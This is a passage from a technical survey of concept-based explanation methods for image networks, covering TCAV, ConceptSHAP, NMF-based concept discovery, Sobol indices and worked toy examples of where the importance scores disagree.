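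Elisha and colleagues built ConEx's CAVs the way other methods do and kept the rest of ConEx fixed, which isolates the effect of the concept direction. They didn't compare ConEx with Visual-TCAV directly, because insertion and deletion score an explanation of the whole prediction, while Visual-TCAV explains one chosen concept at a time.

| Recipe for the CAVs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
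|---|---|---|
| Elisha and colleagues (ConEx) | 59.21 | 8.34 |
| Vielhaben and colleagues (MCD) | 58.16 | 10.22 |
| Zhang and colleagues (ICE) | 57.92 | 9.83 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues (ACE) | 57.45 | 9.58 |
| *Visual-TCAV* | 56.98 | 10.61 |

ConEx's own CAVs rank first and Visual-TCAV's rank last on both insertion and deletion. The three methods in between rank MCD, ICE, ACE on insertion and ACE, ICE, MCD on deletion, from best to worst. The differences in insertion are small, and the comparison gives no margins of error. The scores also don't measure whether a concept has the right name. If ConEx swapped the labels "beak" and "eye", the combined map and its scores would stay the same.

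Two other tests examine the concepts more directly. One uses FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds from which an experimenter can remove single parts to measure how important each one is. Out of a maximum of 1, ConEx scored 0.78 for covering all the important parts, 0.64 for covering only those parts, and 0.92 for telling classes apart. The best pixel methods scored slightly lower, at 0.76, 0.61 and 0.88. For this test, Elisha and colleagues gave ConEx the birds' real parts as its concepts, so the result supports its maps and weights but not its concept discovery.

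They also asked 58 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class. Grobrügge and colleagues had used this task and found that ACE's concepts were hard to recognise. People chose correctly 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, 58 per cent with ACE and 34 per cent with MCD. Concepts that begin as phrases from a language model should be easier for people to recognise than clusters of activations, but this doesn't show whether the network divides up the picture in the same way.

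### Only the strongest matches

A concept map uses the same direction for every picture, and at many positions the match with that direction is an unreliable sign of the concept. In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this in transformers, which split a picture into patches, or a text into pieces of words, and compute activations for each piece. Their example is a picture of a dog reflected in a car's mirror. The maps for "animal" and "person" are both strong in the same place, although there is no person, and the map for "car" is weak over much of the car.

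Across several datasets, they found that the scores of pieces inside a labelled concept overlapped heavily with those of pieces from inputs without it. Only the highest scores were clearly separate. Most inputs that contained the concept had at least one such piece, which Goldberg and colleagues call a SuperActivator. To decide whether a concept is present at all, it was better to look for one of these than to average the scores. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, this raised the F1 score from 0.69 for the best alternative to 0.83. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

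Goldberg and colleagues then used the strongest pieces, the SuperActivators, to locate concepts. Usually, a heatmap method estimates how much each piece contributes to the input's match with the global concept vector. The researchers replaced that vector with the average activations of the SuperActivators in the same input. They compared the resulting regions with labelled ones, using nine heatmap methods, several ways of finding concepts and several models.

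Across three image datasets and one text dataset, the local average equals or beats the global vector in 272 of 288 combinations, or 94 per cent. The gain varies. With LIME and a CLIP model on COCO, F1 rises from 0.29 to 0.40, while with FullGrad it stays at 0.43. Many of the smaller gains are within the reported margins of error.

The result reverses for the simplest kind of map, which takes the dot product of each piece with the concept vector and uses no heatmap method. These maps are the closest counterpart to those in Visual-TCAV and ConEx. When the vectors come from a linear classifier, as in TCAV, the global vector does better on these maps for every dataset and model in the same comparison. On COCO, it scores 0.63 against 0.53 with CLIP and 0.65 against 0.50 with a Llama model. A likely reason is that the average of a few patches fits those patches too closely. If the strongest patches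 for "person" all show a face, the legs will match their average less well than they match a direction learned from many people.

For that CLIP model, the plain map's 0.63 is also well above any score the heatmap methods reach on COCO with either version, though some of them score higher than the plain map on other datasets. The local average therefore improves one way of locating concepts, but it gives no reason to replace the global vector in a concept map. The labelled regions also don't test the class decision, because a map that outlines every person perfectly gets an F1 of 1 even if the presence of people has no effect on the classifier's output.

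## Scoring the same concepts with different importance measures (matrix factorisation)

ACE and ConceptSHAP find different concepts and also score them differently, so a conflict between their rankings could come from either step. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. It treats concept discovery as approximating a table of activations, which gives every image one coordinate per concept. Many formulas can then score the same coordinates, so any disagreement between the scores must come from the formulas.

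### One table written as two smaller ones

Put the activations of n images into a matrix A, with one row per image. A discovery method looks for two smaller matrices, U and V, such that

A ≈ U Vᵀ

The columns of V are the concept directions. Each row of U holds one image's coefficients, which are the amounts of each concept that add up to roughly that image's activations. The methods all try to make the squared difference between the two sides small, but under different constraints:

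- k-means, which ACE uses, allows a single 1 in each row of U and zeros elsewhere, so every segment belongs to exactly one concept.
- PCA requires the columns of V to be perpendicular and of length one.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V. Zhang and colleagues' method ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) and CRAFT both use it.
- A sparse autoencoder computes U from A with a small neural network and limits the number of non-zero coefficients in each row.

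In an invented layer with three activations, the direction for stripes is (2, 1, 0) and the direction for grass is (0, 1, 3).

| Image | Activations (row of A) | Stripes coefficient | Grass coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 6 | 0 | 2 |

The second row is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3), and the other two rows are also reproduced exactly. With two clusters, k-means would group images 1 and 2 and rebuild both as their average, (4, 2.5, 1.5), so the grass in image 2 would no longer distinguish it from image 1. PCA with two directions could rebuild the table exactly, but its first direction would have only positive entries, so the second would need some negative ones to be perpendicular to it. A concept that consists partly of negative activations is hard to picture, and PCA's reconstruction of an image can contain negative activations,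 which the layer never produces.

The factorisation doesn't fix the scale of each concept. For example, doubling the stripes direction and halving its coefficients leaves A unchanged. The choice of scale affects some of the scores below.

### Three methods, five measures

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the last hidden layer of EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, using ten ImageNet classes. The table lists the results for the networks in that order.

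| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distance between original and rebuilt distributions (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
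| Implausibility of single rebuilt images (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

No method is best on every measure. PCA has the lowest reconstruction error, as a theorem guarantees, and k-means has the sparsest coefficients and the most stable concepts. NMF ranks second on all three of these measures for every network, and Fel, Boutin and colleagues choose it as a compromise.

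To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the concepts as well as possible and compared the angles between them. This measure may make k-means look more stable than it is. Its directions are averages of non-negative activations from a single class, so even the directions of unrelated clusters are probably similar. PCA's directions are perpendicular, so a wrongly paired concept counts as a complete mismatch.

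The reconstruction errors are large for all three methods. If the error is the length of the missing part divided by the length of the original activations, NMF's error of 0.57 on ResNet50 means it loses about a third of their squared length. Every score computed from the coefficients describes how the network responds to the rebuilt activations, which may differ from its response to the originals.

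### From coefficients to scores

To score the concepts, Fel, Boutin and colleagues feed the rebuilt activations uVᵀ of an image into the rest of the network, h, and treat the coefficients u as its inputs. Any method that scores pixels can then score concepts. With y for the class logit, the main options are:

- Gradient: the rate at which y changes with a concept's coefficient uᵢ. This is TCAV's sensitivity, before TCAV reduces it to a sign and counts.
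- Gradient times input: the same rate multiplied by uᵢ.
- Integrated gradients: uᵢ multiplied by the average gradient on the way from zero to the actual coefficients.
- Occlusion: the fall in y when uᵢ becomes zero.
- RISE: the average of y when random factors between 0 and 1 shrink the other concepts and concept i stays whole.
- Total Sobol index: the share of the variation in y that involves concept i, alone or in combination, when random factors between 0 and 1 shrink all the concepts.

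They also adapt three tests from research on heatmaps. Concept deletion sets the coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the logit after each step. The logit falls quickly if the ranking is faithful, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Concept insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and restores the most important first, so a larger area is better. Concept fidelity removes random fixed-size groups of concepts and calculates the correlation between the sum of each group's importance scores and the fall in the logit. The best possible value is 1.

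### Why the formulas coincide at the last layer

In many image networks, only one linear step separates the last hidden layer from the logits. The logit is y = a · w + b, where a stands for the activations, w for the weights of the class and b for a constant. Replacing a with the rebuilt activations gives

y = b + Σᵢ uᵢ (vᵢ · w)

where vᵢ is the direction of concept i. The logit is now a sum with one term per concept, so the scores are easy to work out:

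- The gradient is vᵢ · w, which is the same for every image.
- Gradient times input is the whole term, uᵢ(vᵢ · w).
- Integrated gradients gives the same term, because the gradient is constant along the path. (The published derivation has an extra factor of ½, which doesn't affect the ranking.)
- Occlusion removes exactly one term from the sum, so the fall in y equals that term.
- RISE gives half the term plus an amount that is the same for all concepts, so the order is the same.

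Deleting a group of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their terms, so deleting the largest term first lowers it fastest. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are all optimal on the three tests at this layer. For deletion and insertion, any other score that puts the terms in the same order is also optimal.

The plain gradient can rank a concept first even when another contributes more to the logit. Suppose the weights for zebra are (1, 0, 1) and b is 0. Image 2 then has a logit of 7, of which stripes contribute 2 × 2 = 4 and grass 1 × 3 = 3. Deleting stripes first lowers the logit to 3. But the gradient is 2 for stripes and 3 for grass, so if we rank by gradient, we delete grass first and lower the logit only to 4. The gradient also depends on the arbitrary scale of the concepts. If the stripes direction were twice as long,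 its gradient would be 4 and stripes would rank first, but their contribution would still be 4.

TCAV avoids the problem of scale by using only the share of positive signs, but at this layer it can't rank concepts whose gradients have the same sign, such as stripes and grass. The gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score is 1 for every concept with a positive gradient and 0 for every concept with a negative one.

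For the same sum, a concept's Sobol index is its squared term divided by the sum of all the squared terms, a result that Fel, Boutin and colleagues don't derive. This gives 16/25 = 0.64 for stripes and 9/25 = 0.36 for grass. The index ranks concepts in the same order as their contributions as long as no contribution is negative. If a third concept contributed −5, it would get the highest Sobol index, although deleting it would raise the logit.

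### Why they part earlier in the network

The formulas no longer give the same answer for an earlier layer, because there are further non-linear steps between that layer and the logit. Suppose the logit in the example is capped at 5, so image 2 has a logit of 5 instead of 7.

| Measure | Stripes, linear | Grass, linear | Stripes, capped | Grass, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
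| Gradient times input | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 3 | 2.86 | 2.14 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

With the cap, a small change in either concept has no effect, so both gradient measures are zero. Integrated gradients divides the whole logit of 5 between the concepts. Occlusion accounts for only 3 of it, because each concept can partly make up for the loss of the other. The Sobol indices now add up to slightly more than 1 because both indices include the interaction between the concepts.

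Fel, Boutin and colleagues tested eight measures on four blocks of ResNet50 and found that, on average, results on all three tests improved towards the end of the network. They conclude that the last hidden layer is best for both steps, but a user who wants to know about textures or colours may need an earlier layer, where the proof doesn't apply.

The optimality result also has a narrow meaning. The deletion test removes the same directions that are being scored, and occlusion is the first step of that test. If a direction mixes stripes with something else, an optimal score measures the effect of the mixture.

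### TCAV, Sobol and exact contributions

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) introduced the Sobol index as a concept score because gradients in large networks are noisy and become noisier further from the output. Fel, Picard and colleagues ranked the same NMF concepts by Sobol index and by TCAV score, and ran deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves in both. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same result for concepts from PCA and two other factorisations, so the result doesn't depend on NMF. The later discovery method *FACE* adopted Sobol indices because of the CRAFT comparison.

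This is good evidence against ranking concepts by TCAV score, but weaker evidence for Sobol indices in particular. The TCAV score can't separate concepts with the same sign, so it is easy to outperform at the last layer, and gradient times input takes less computation there than Sobol indices do.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) compared Sobol indices with exact concept contributions in *FaCT*. They placed sparse autoencoders inside networks whose layers can be written as weighted sums, with weights that depend on the image. Each logit then splits exactly into concept contributions, even at early layers. On 400 images from 50 ImageNet classes, they deleted concepts in order of gradient, Sobol index or exact contribution, using the same concepts for all three orderings at each layer. Deleting by exact contribution made both the logit and the accuracy fall fastest, and its lead was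 largest at the earlier layers, where the formulas should differ most.

At an early layer, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a handful of concepts that were active on every image and probably represented the average activations. Protecting these concepts from deletion prevented the collapse, and the exact contributions still performed best. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because, with 8,192 to 16,384 concepts, even a coarse estimate took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image. The researchers therefore used 4 sampling designs where CRAFT had used 32, so some of the difference in performance may be sampling noise. The result shows how far the usual scores can fall short, but it doesn't offer a direct replacement, because ordinary networks don't provide exact contributions at early layers in this way.

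### A different question gives a different ranking

The ranking depends on which output the score explains, even when the formula and the set of concepts stay the same. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) extracted ten NMF concepts per class from the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 and applied integrated gradients to the difference between two logits. For beagles, one concept was very important to the class as a whole but much less important for distinguishing beagles from English foxhounds. Another had a strongly negative score for that pair, so it favoured "foxhound", although a class-wide ranking that ignored signs would have listed it as a beagle concept.

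They tested the rankings by deleting two concepts at a time for 202 pairs of classes. Deleting the concepts they had scored highest changed the difference between the logits more than deleting random ones. The advantage over the class-wide ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the other class. Because NMF loses information, they also removed the directions from the real activations. The order and signs of the scores held up, but they advise caution about the exact sizes.

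### Do people learn more from CRAFT?

CRAFT also finds the concepts differently. It collects images that the network assigns to a class, including wrongly classified ones, and factorises the activations of square crops from them. Using crops avoids ACE's grey surrounds, and many networks are trained on crops. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops where that concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. It can also trace a concept's coefficient back to the pixels to make a concept map.

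Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped people predict a network's answers on new images. They divided the accuracy of people who had seen explanations by the accuracy of people who hadn't, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT with concept maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
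| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap method for each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT did best in the first task, where the network had a bias for participants to discover, but its lead over heatmaps in the second task was small. No explanation helped in the fox task, and the concept methods apparently made people's predictions worse. The fair comparison with ACE is CRAFT without maps, which scored higher than ACE in all three tasks. Since the two methods differ in their crops, factorisation and importance score, the study can't show which of these led to CRAFT's higher scores.

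In a separate test, people looked for the odd one out among five crops from the same class. Machine learning experts were right 70 per cent of the time and non-experts 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Splitting the concepts at an earlier layer raised accuracy to 75 per cent for experts and 67 per cent for non-experts, though the gain was statistically significant only for the non-experts.

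### HU-MCD, ACE and MCD

Grobrügge and colleagues compared ACE with HU-MCD (Human-Understandable Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery). HU-MCD uses the Segment Anything Model to segment 400 photographs per class, and discards activations that come only from outside a segment instead of filling the surroundings with grey. It then groups the segments and, like Vielhaben and colleagues' MCD, gives each group several directions instead of one. The importance of a concept in an image is the dot product of the class weights with the part of the activations that lies in the concept's directions. This is the same kind of contribution as uᵢ(vᵢ · w). The concepts' contributions and a remainder that no concept covers add up to the logit.

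The 41 people who did the matching test saw concepts from all three methods in random order. They also gave a one- or two-word description of each concept they recognised, and Grobrügge and colleagues used word vectors to measure how similar the descriptions were.

| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
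| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61% | 38% | 38% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

MCD's concepts were about as recognisable as ACE's but harder to tell apart, because several concepts for one class often looked alike. HU-MCD's lead is large, but its segments come from a model trained on human-drawn outlines, which should make the concepts easier to recognise regardless of how the network uses them. The study also excluded anyone who scored below 20 per cent, which raises the averages somewhat.

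HU-MCD also did best when the researchers deleted concepts from 500 photographs, and did at least about as well as MCD when they inserted them. These tests mask regions of the image, whereas Fel, Boutin and colleagues set coefficients to zero, so the curves aren't comparable. It is also unclear why ACE did poorly. HU-MCD and MCD ranked the concepts separately for each image, while ACE used one TCAV ranking for the whole class, so better contribution scores might have improved ACE's curves without any change to its concepts.

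### The missing rank correlations

No published study appears to report the rank correlation between TCAV scores, ConceptSHAP values and other concept scores for the same trained network and concepts. Researchers instead compare each ranking with a deletion test or a known answer. Two rankings can do equally well on such a test while ordering the concepts differently. In Yeh and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, the correlation between ConceptSHAP and the effect of added text was 0, but the experiment covered only four concepts and did not include TCAV scores.

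At the last layer, the algebra shows that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion rank the concepts in a single image identically, with a rank correlation of exactly 1. TCAV scores at this layer are 0 or 1, so they leave most of the order undecided. Shapley values that divided the logit among the concepts would also equal the contributions, because each concept adds the same amount to the logit whichever concepts are already included. ConceptSHAP divides accuracy instead, so it can give a different order even where the logit is a simple sum. Experiments are needed to measure how far the rankings differ at earlier layers.

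*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the closest experiments. The researchers applied eight scores, including two based on CAVs, to the same concepts in 90 networks trained on simulated images. Their own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts at once, so that a concept gets little credit for merely being correlated with another. The researchers knew each concept's true share of the variation because they could change each concept in the simulator. On a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement), ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the last two hidden layers, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of the other scores. The test compares every score with a concept's share of the layer's variation, which is what ICON estimates. A concept can account for much of that variation and have little effect on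 the logit, so the test doesn't show which score best explains a prediction.

In Rane and colleagues' test on skin images, two CAV scores disagreed about the same network. The network had never seen a timestamp in training. They added one to test images and varied how often it appeared together with a microscope artefact that the network did use. One CAV score gave the timestamp about 9 per cent of the total importance throughout, while the other ranged from 0.5 to 11 per cent. ICON stayed below 1 per cent. Rane and colleagues take zero as the right answer because the network can't have learned to rely on the timestamp. That is reasonable, but a network may still react to an unfamiliar mark. To rule this out, they would have to add and remove the timestamp and record the logit.

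## Two small networks on which the scores disagree

Two CAV scores gave different importance to the timestamp in Rane and colleagues' study, and the cause could have been noise, the example images or the formulas. The two networks in this section are made up for illustration and are small enough to rule out the first two causes. Each has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and one logit. The concept directions are the two axes, so concept 1 is a₁ and concept 2 is a₂. There is no probe set, and readers can check every score by hand.

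This section uses a simplified completeness score. Yeh and colleagues train a map that rebuilds the activations from the concepts, whereas the score here uses the best possible rule for predicting the class directly from the allowed concepts.

### A logit that has stopped rising

The first network calculates

logit = 4·min(a₁, 1) + 0.1·a₂

The first term grows until a₁ reaches 1 and then stays at 4. Inputs in the class have activations (2, 1), all others have (0, 1), and the two kinds are equally common. The network predicts the class when the logit exceeds 2. The logit is 4.1 for inputs in the class and 0.1 for the rest, so the network is always right, entirely because of concept 1.

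For the TCAV score, we need the gradient at (2, 1). A small change in a₁ leaves min(a₁, 1) at 1, so the sensitivity to concept 1 is 0. The sensitivity to concept 2 is 0.1. The TCAV score is therefore 0 for concept 1, because none of the class inputs has a positive sensitivity to it, and 1 for concept 2, because all of them do.

Integrated gradients follow the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The gradient with respect to a₁ is 4 on the first half of the path, until a₁ reaches 1, and 0 on the second half, so it averages 2. Multiplying this average by the activation gives a₁ an attribution of 2 × 2 = 4. The gradient with respect to a₂ is 0.1 throughout, so its attribution is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The two attributions add up to 4.1, the full rise in the logit.

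For ConceptSHAP, we compare accuracies with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Knowing a₁ is enough to get every input right, so concept 1 alone has a completeness of (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1. Knowing a₂ is no help, because it is 1 for every input, so concept 2 alone has a completeness of 0. Together they have a completeness of 1. Whichever concept is added first, concept 1 raises the completeness by 1 and concept 2 by 0, so their ConceptSHAP values are 1 and 0.

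TCAV ranks concept 2 first, and the other two scores rank concept 1 first. The sensitivities behind the TCAV scores are correct, since raising a₁ from 2 to 2.1 leaves the logit unchanged. But Schnoor and colleagues point out that sensitivities of exactly zero also produce a TCAV score of 0, which a user would normally take to mean that concept 1 counts against the class.

Reversing the CAV reveals this mistake. If a concept opposes the class on every input, reversing its CAV gives a score of 1. Here both directions score 0, which can happen only if every sensitivity is exactly zero. Schnoor and colleagues' own α-TCAV counts each zero sensitivity as 0.5, so concept 1 would get the neutral score of 0.5. Concept 1 would then no longer appear to oppose the class, but it would still wrongly rank below concept 2, which has a positive sensitivity and so always scores above 0.5.

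In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) developed integrated gradients partly because the plain gradient misses an input feature once the output has stopped rising. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) pointed out that TCAV's sensitivity has the same weakness, and projected integrated gradients, rather than the plain gradient, onto the CAV.

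Schrouff and colleagues also found something like concept 2 in a trained network. They taught a small network to tell horizontal from vertical bars, which were red or green regardless of orientation. It classified every test image correctly, but colour still passed TCAV's significance test in two of the three layers, although with smaller sensitivities than orientation. With the integrated version and a black image as the baseline, colour was no longer significant. Perfect accuracy doesn't prove that colour had no effect on the logit. It may have had a tiny one, as concept 2 does. In that case TCAV got the sign right, and the user would be wrong only to think that colour mattered.

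### How much of the concept to remove

Integrated gradients rank the concepts sensibly in this network only when the path starts low enough. Starting from the average of the inputs outside the class, (0, 1), gives attributions of 4 and 0. Starting from the average of all inputs, (1, 1), gives 0 for both, because the logit has already reached its maximum of 4.1 there.

One of Schrouff and colleagues' baselines subtracts a chosen amount of the concept from the activations, and the attribution is the difference between the outputs before and after. In the first network, removing 1 unit of concept 1 gives an attribution of 0, removing 1.5 units gives 2, and removing 2 units gives 4. An attribution of 0 may therefore mean only that too little of the concept was removed. The choice of baseline hardly affected De Santis and colleagues' rankings of pictures, so the problem may be rarer in practice,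 at least for concepts closely tied to their class.

### Two concepts that matter only together

The second network follows Yeh and colleagues' exclusive-or example, in which the output is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present:

logit = a₁ + a₂ − 2·a₁·a₂

Each activation is 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally likely. The class consists of the inputs with a logit of 1. The sensitivity to concept 1 is 1 − 2a₂, and the sensitivity to concept 2 is 1 − 2a₁.

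| Input (a₁, a₂) | Logit | In the class? | Sensitivity to concept 1 | Sensitivity to concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | No | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | Yes | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | No | −1 | −1 |

Each concept has a positive sensitivity on one of the two class inputs, so both TCAV scores are 0.5, which is neutral. The significance test of Kim and colleagues would therefore discard both concepts, even though the output depends only on them. Comparing their scores with those of random directions wouldn't help either. The gradients at the two class inputs are exact opposites, so every direction scores 0.5 except the diagonal, along which both sensitivities are zero.

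ConceptSHAP also gives 0.5 to each concept. Half of the inputs with a₁ = 1 belong to the class, and so do half of those with a₁ = 0, so concept 1 alone has a completeness of 0. The same is true of concept 2, but the two together have a completeness of 1. The first concept added therefore contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each concept averages 0.5 over the two possible orders. On this scale, 0.5 is half of everything there is to explain, so the scores suggest that only these two concepts matter. The raw TCAV scores are identical, but they suggest that neither concept matters.

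We can also switch a concept on and measure the change in the logit. Changing a₁ from 0 to 1 raises the logit by 1 if concept 2 is absent and lowers it by 1 if concept 2 is present. The average effect is 0, but the average absolute effect is 1. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a TCAV score near 0.5 as "no consistent effect", which is therefore accurate here, while "neutral" is misleading.

Yeh and colleagues attribute TCAV's difficulty with exclusive-or to its reliance on a first-order approximation. That doesn't quite explain the result for this network, where every sensitivity is 1 or −1 and the gradient therefore registers both concepts. The signs cancel out only when TCAV counts them over the class. But the formula (a₁ + a₂)(2 − a₁ − a₂) gives the same logit as this network at each of the four inputs, and its gradient is zero at both class inputs. The TCAV scores then drop to 0, as Yeh and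 colleagues' explanation would predict, while the ConceptSHAP values stay at 0.5. TCAV thus depends on how the logit behaves between the inputs the network can receive, whereas ConceptSHAP depends only on which inputs belong to the class.

ConceptSHAP can also give a small value to an essential concept. In Yeh and colleagues' general version, the output is the exclusive-or of m concepts, and if any one is left out, the rest predict it no better than chance. With ten concepts, each gets a value of 0.1, but leaving one out lowers completeness from 1 to 0. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to count a feature's joint effects with others. A pure effect measures the feature on its own, a full effect measures it with all the others present, and a partial effect is the Shapley average. For each of the ten concepts, these would be 0, 1 and 0.1.

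Herbinger and colleagues propose splitting the inputs into groups within which such measures agree. In one of their examples, the model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The pure effect of x₁ averages to zero over all inputs, but it is 3x₁ in the group where x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ in the group where x₂ is −1. Within each group, it equals the full effect. In the exclusive-or network, we would split the inputs by concept 2. Switching concept 1 on would then always raise the logit in one group and always lower it in the other.

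Scores for single inputs can also show differences that a class average hides. In the exclusive-or network, integrated gradients from zero give concepts 1 and 2 scores of 1 and 0 at the input (1, 0), and 0 and 1 at (0, 1), so either concept alone can put an input in the class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues use attributions of this kind to group the images of a class by the concepts that matter most to each. For lemons, peel texture was the most important concept in about 90 per cent of the images, so a class average would conceal little, whereas it conceals a lot in the exclusive-or network. Even the scores for single inputs are incomplete, because they give concept 2 no credit for being absent at (1, 0), although adding it would take the input out of the class.

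### The question behind each number

The scores differ because each measures the effect of a different change. For the exclusive-or network, the table gives the integrated gradients averaged over the two class inputs.

| Score | Question | First network (concept 1, concept 2) | Exclusive-or (each concept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | On what share of the class's inputs would a small nudge towards the concept raise the logit? | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
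| Integrated gradients from zero | How much of the logit's change from the baseline belongs to the concept? | 4, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ConceptSHAP | How much accuracy is lost without the concept, averaged over the sets it could belong to? | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Average effect | How much does the logit change on average when the concept goes from absent to present? | 4, 0.1 | 0 |
| Average absolute effect | How large is that change, whatever its direction? | 4, 0.1 | 1 |

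Some of these questions must have the same answer if the logit is a weighted sum, as it is at the last layer of many image networks. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that a method must then return the gradient times the input if its attributions add up to the change in the output, respond to the right features and combine linearly.

Nudging concepts can still rank them differently from removing them, as it did for stripes and grass at the last layer. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with two investments. The one with the higher return contributes less because less money went into it. The two rankings are sure to match only if the amounts are comparable, for instance if every concept is 0 when absent and 1 when present. Then the rate of change,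 the drop from removing a concept that is present and the effect of switching it on all equal the concept's weight.

TCAV and ConceptSHAP can disagree because TCAV gives every concept with a positive weight a score of 1, while ConceptSHAP depends on the network's decision threshold. For example, two networks might compute the same logit, 3a₁ + 2a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are each 0 or 1 and the four possible inputs are equally likely. If the first network predicts the class when the logit is above 2.5, concept 1 alone determines the prediction, so the ConceptSHAP values are 1 and 0. If the second predicts the class when the logit is above 4, it needs both concepts, so each gets 0.5. TCAV gives both concepts a score of 1 in both networks.

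### When a disagreement means that something is wrong

Two scores contradict each other only if they imply different results for the same change to the same network. In the first network, TCAV's sensitivity of 0 means that a slight increase in a₁ does not change the logit, and the attribution of 4 is how much the logit falls when a₁ returns to zero. Both scores are correct because they describe different changes. It is false that concept 1 is evidence against the class, because no increase in a₁ lowers the logit and a large enough decrease does. It is also false that the concepts in the exclusive-or network have no effect. Changing the activations and recalculating the logit is enough to reveal both misinterpretations.

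A calculation can also be wrong. If two programs computed integrated gradients for the first network from the same zero baseline, and one returned 3 and 0.1, its result would be wrong because the attributions must add up to 4.1. Checking the sum identifies the faulty program, which comparing the two outputs couldn't do.

Sometimes no single set of scores is the correct one. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), whose output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole increase to x₁, because it is the smaller value all along the path, while Shapley values attribute half to each variable. Both methods account for the full increase, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. No experiment on the function could show which is right, because the disagreement is about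 how to divide a joint effect.

In a trained network, the better ranking can depend on how much of the input the user intends to change. Ancona and colleagues ranked the pixels of a handwritten zero by integrated gradients and by occlusion, which blanks out one pixel at a time, and then removed pixels in each order. Occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion better describes the effect of each pixel in isolation, while integrated gradients better describes the effect of many pixels together.

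## Running the same test twice (sampling noise and the choice of CAV estimator)

The two small networks had exact concept directions, but a real CAV is estimated from a few dozen pictures, and its direction changes slightly with each new draw of random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get a TCAV score of 0.7 from one run and the neutral 0.5 from the next, for the same network and concept. How much the score varies depends partly on the method used to estimate the CAV.

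### Classifiers and averages

Researchers use four main recipes:

- A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the two groups of examples. The original TCAV software uses an SVM by default and trains it with a procedure that itself involves chance.
- Logistic regression fits a formula for the probability that an example shows the concept. The CAV is the list of weights in that formula.
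- The difference of means, also called the pattern CAV, runs from the average of the random examples to the average of the concept examples.
- FastCAV, the recipe of Schmalwasser and colleagues, starts from the average of all the examples instead.

With n₁ random and n₂ concept examples, FastCAV equals the pattern CAV multiplied by n₁/(n₁ + n₂), so the two are identical once scaled to length one. The important choice is therefore between training a classifier and taking a difference of averages, as both of these methods do.

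### A good detector can point the wrong way

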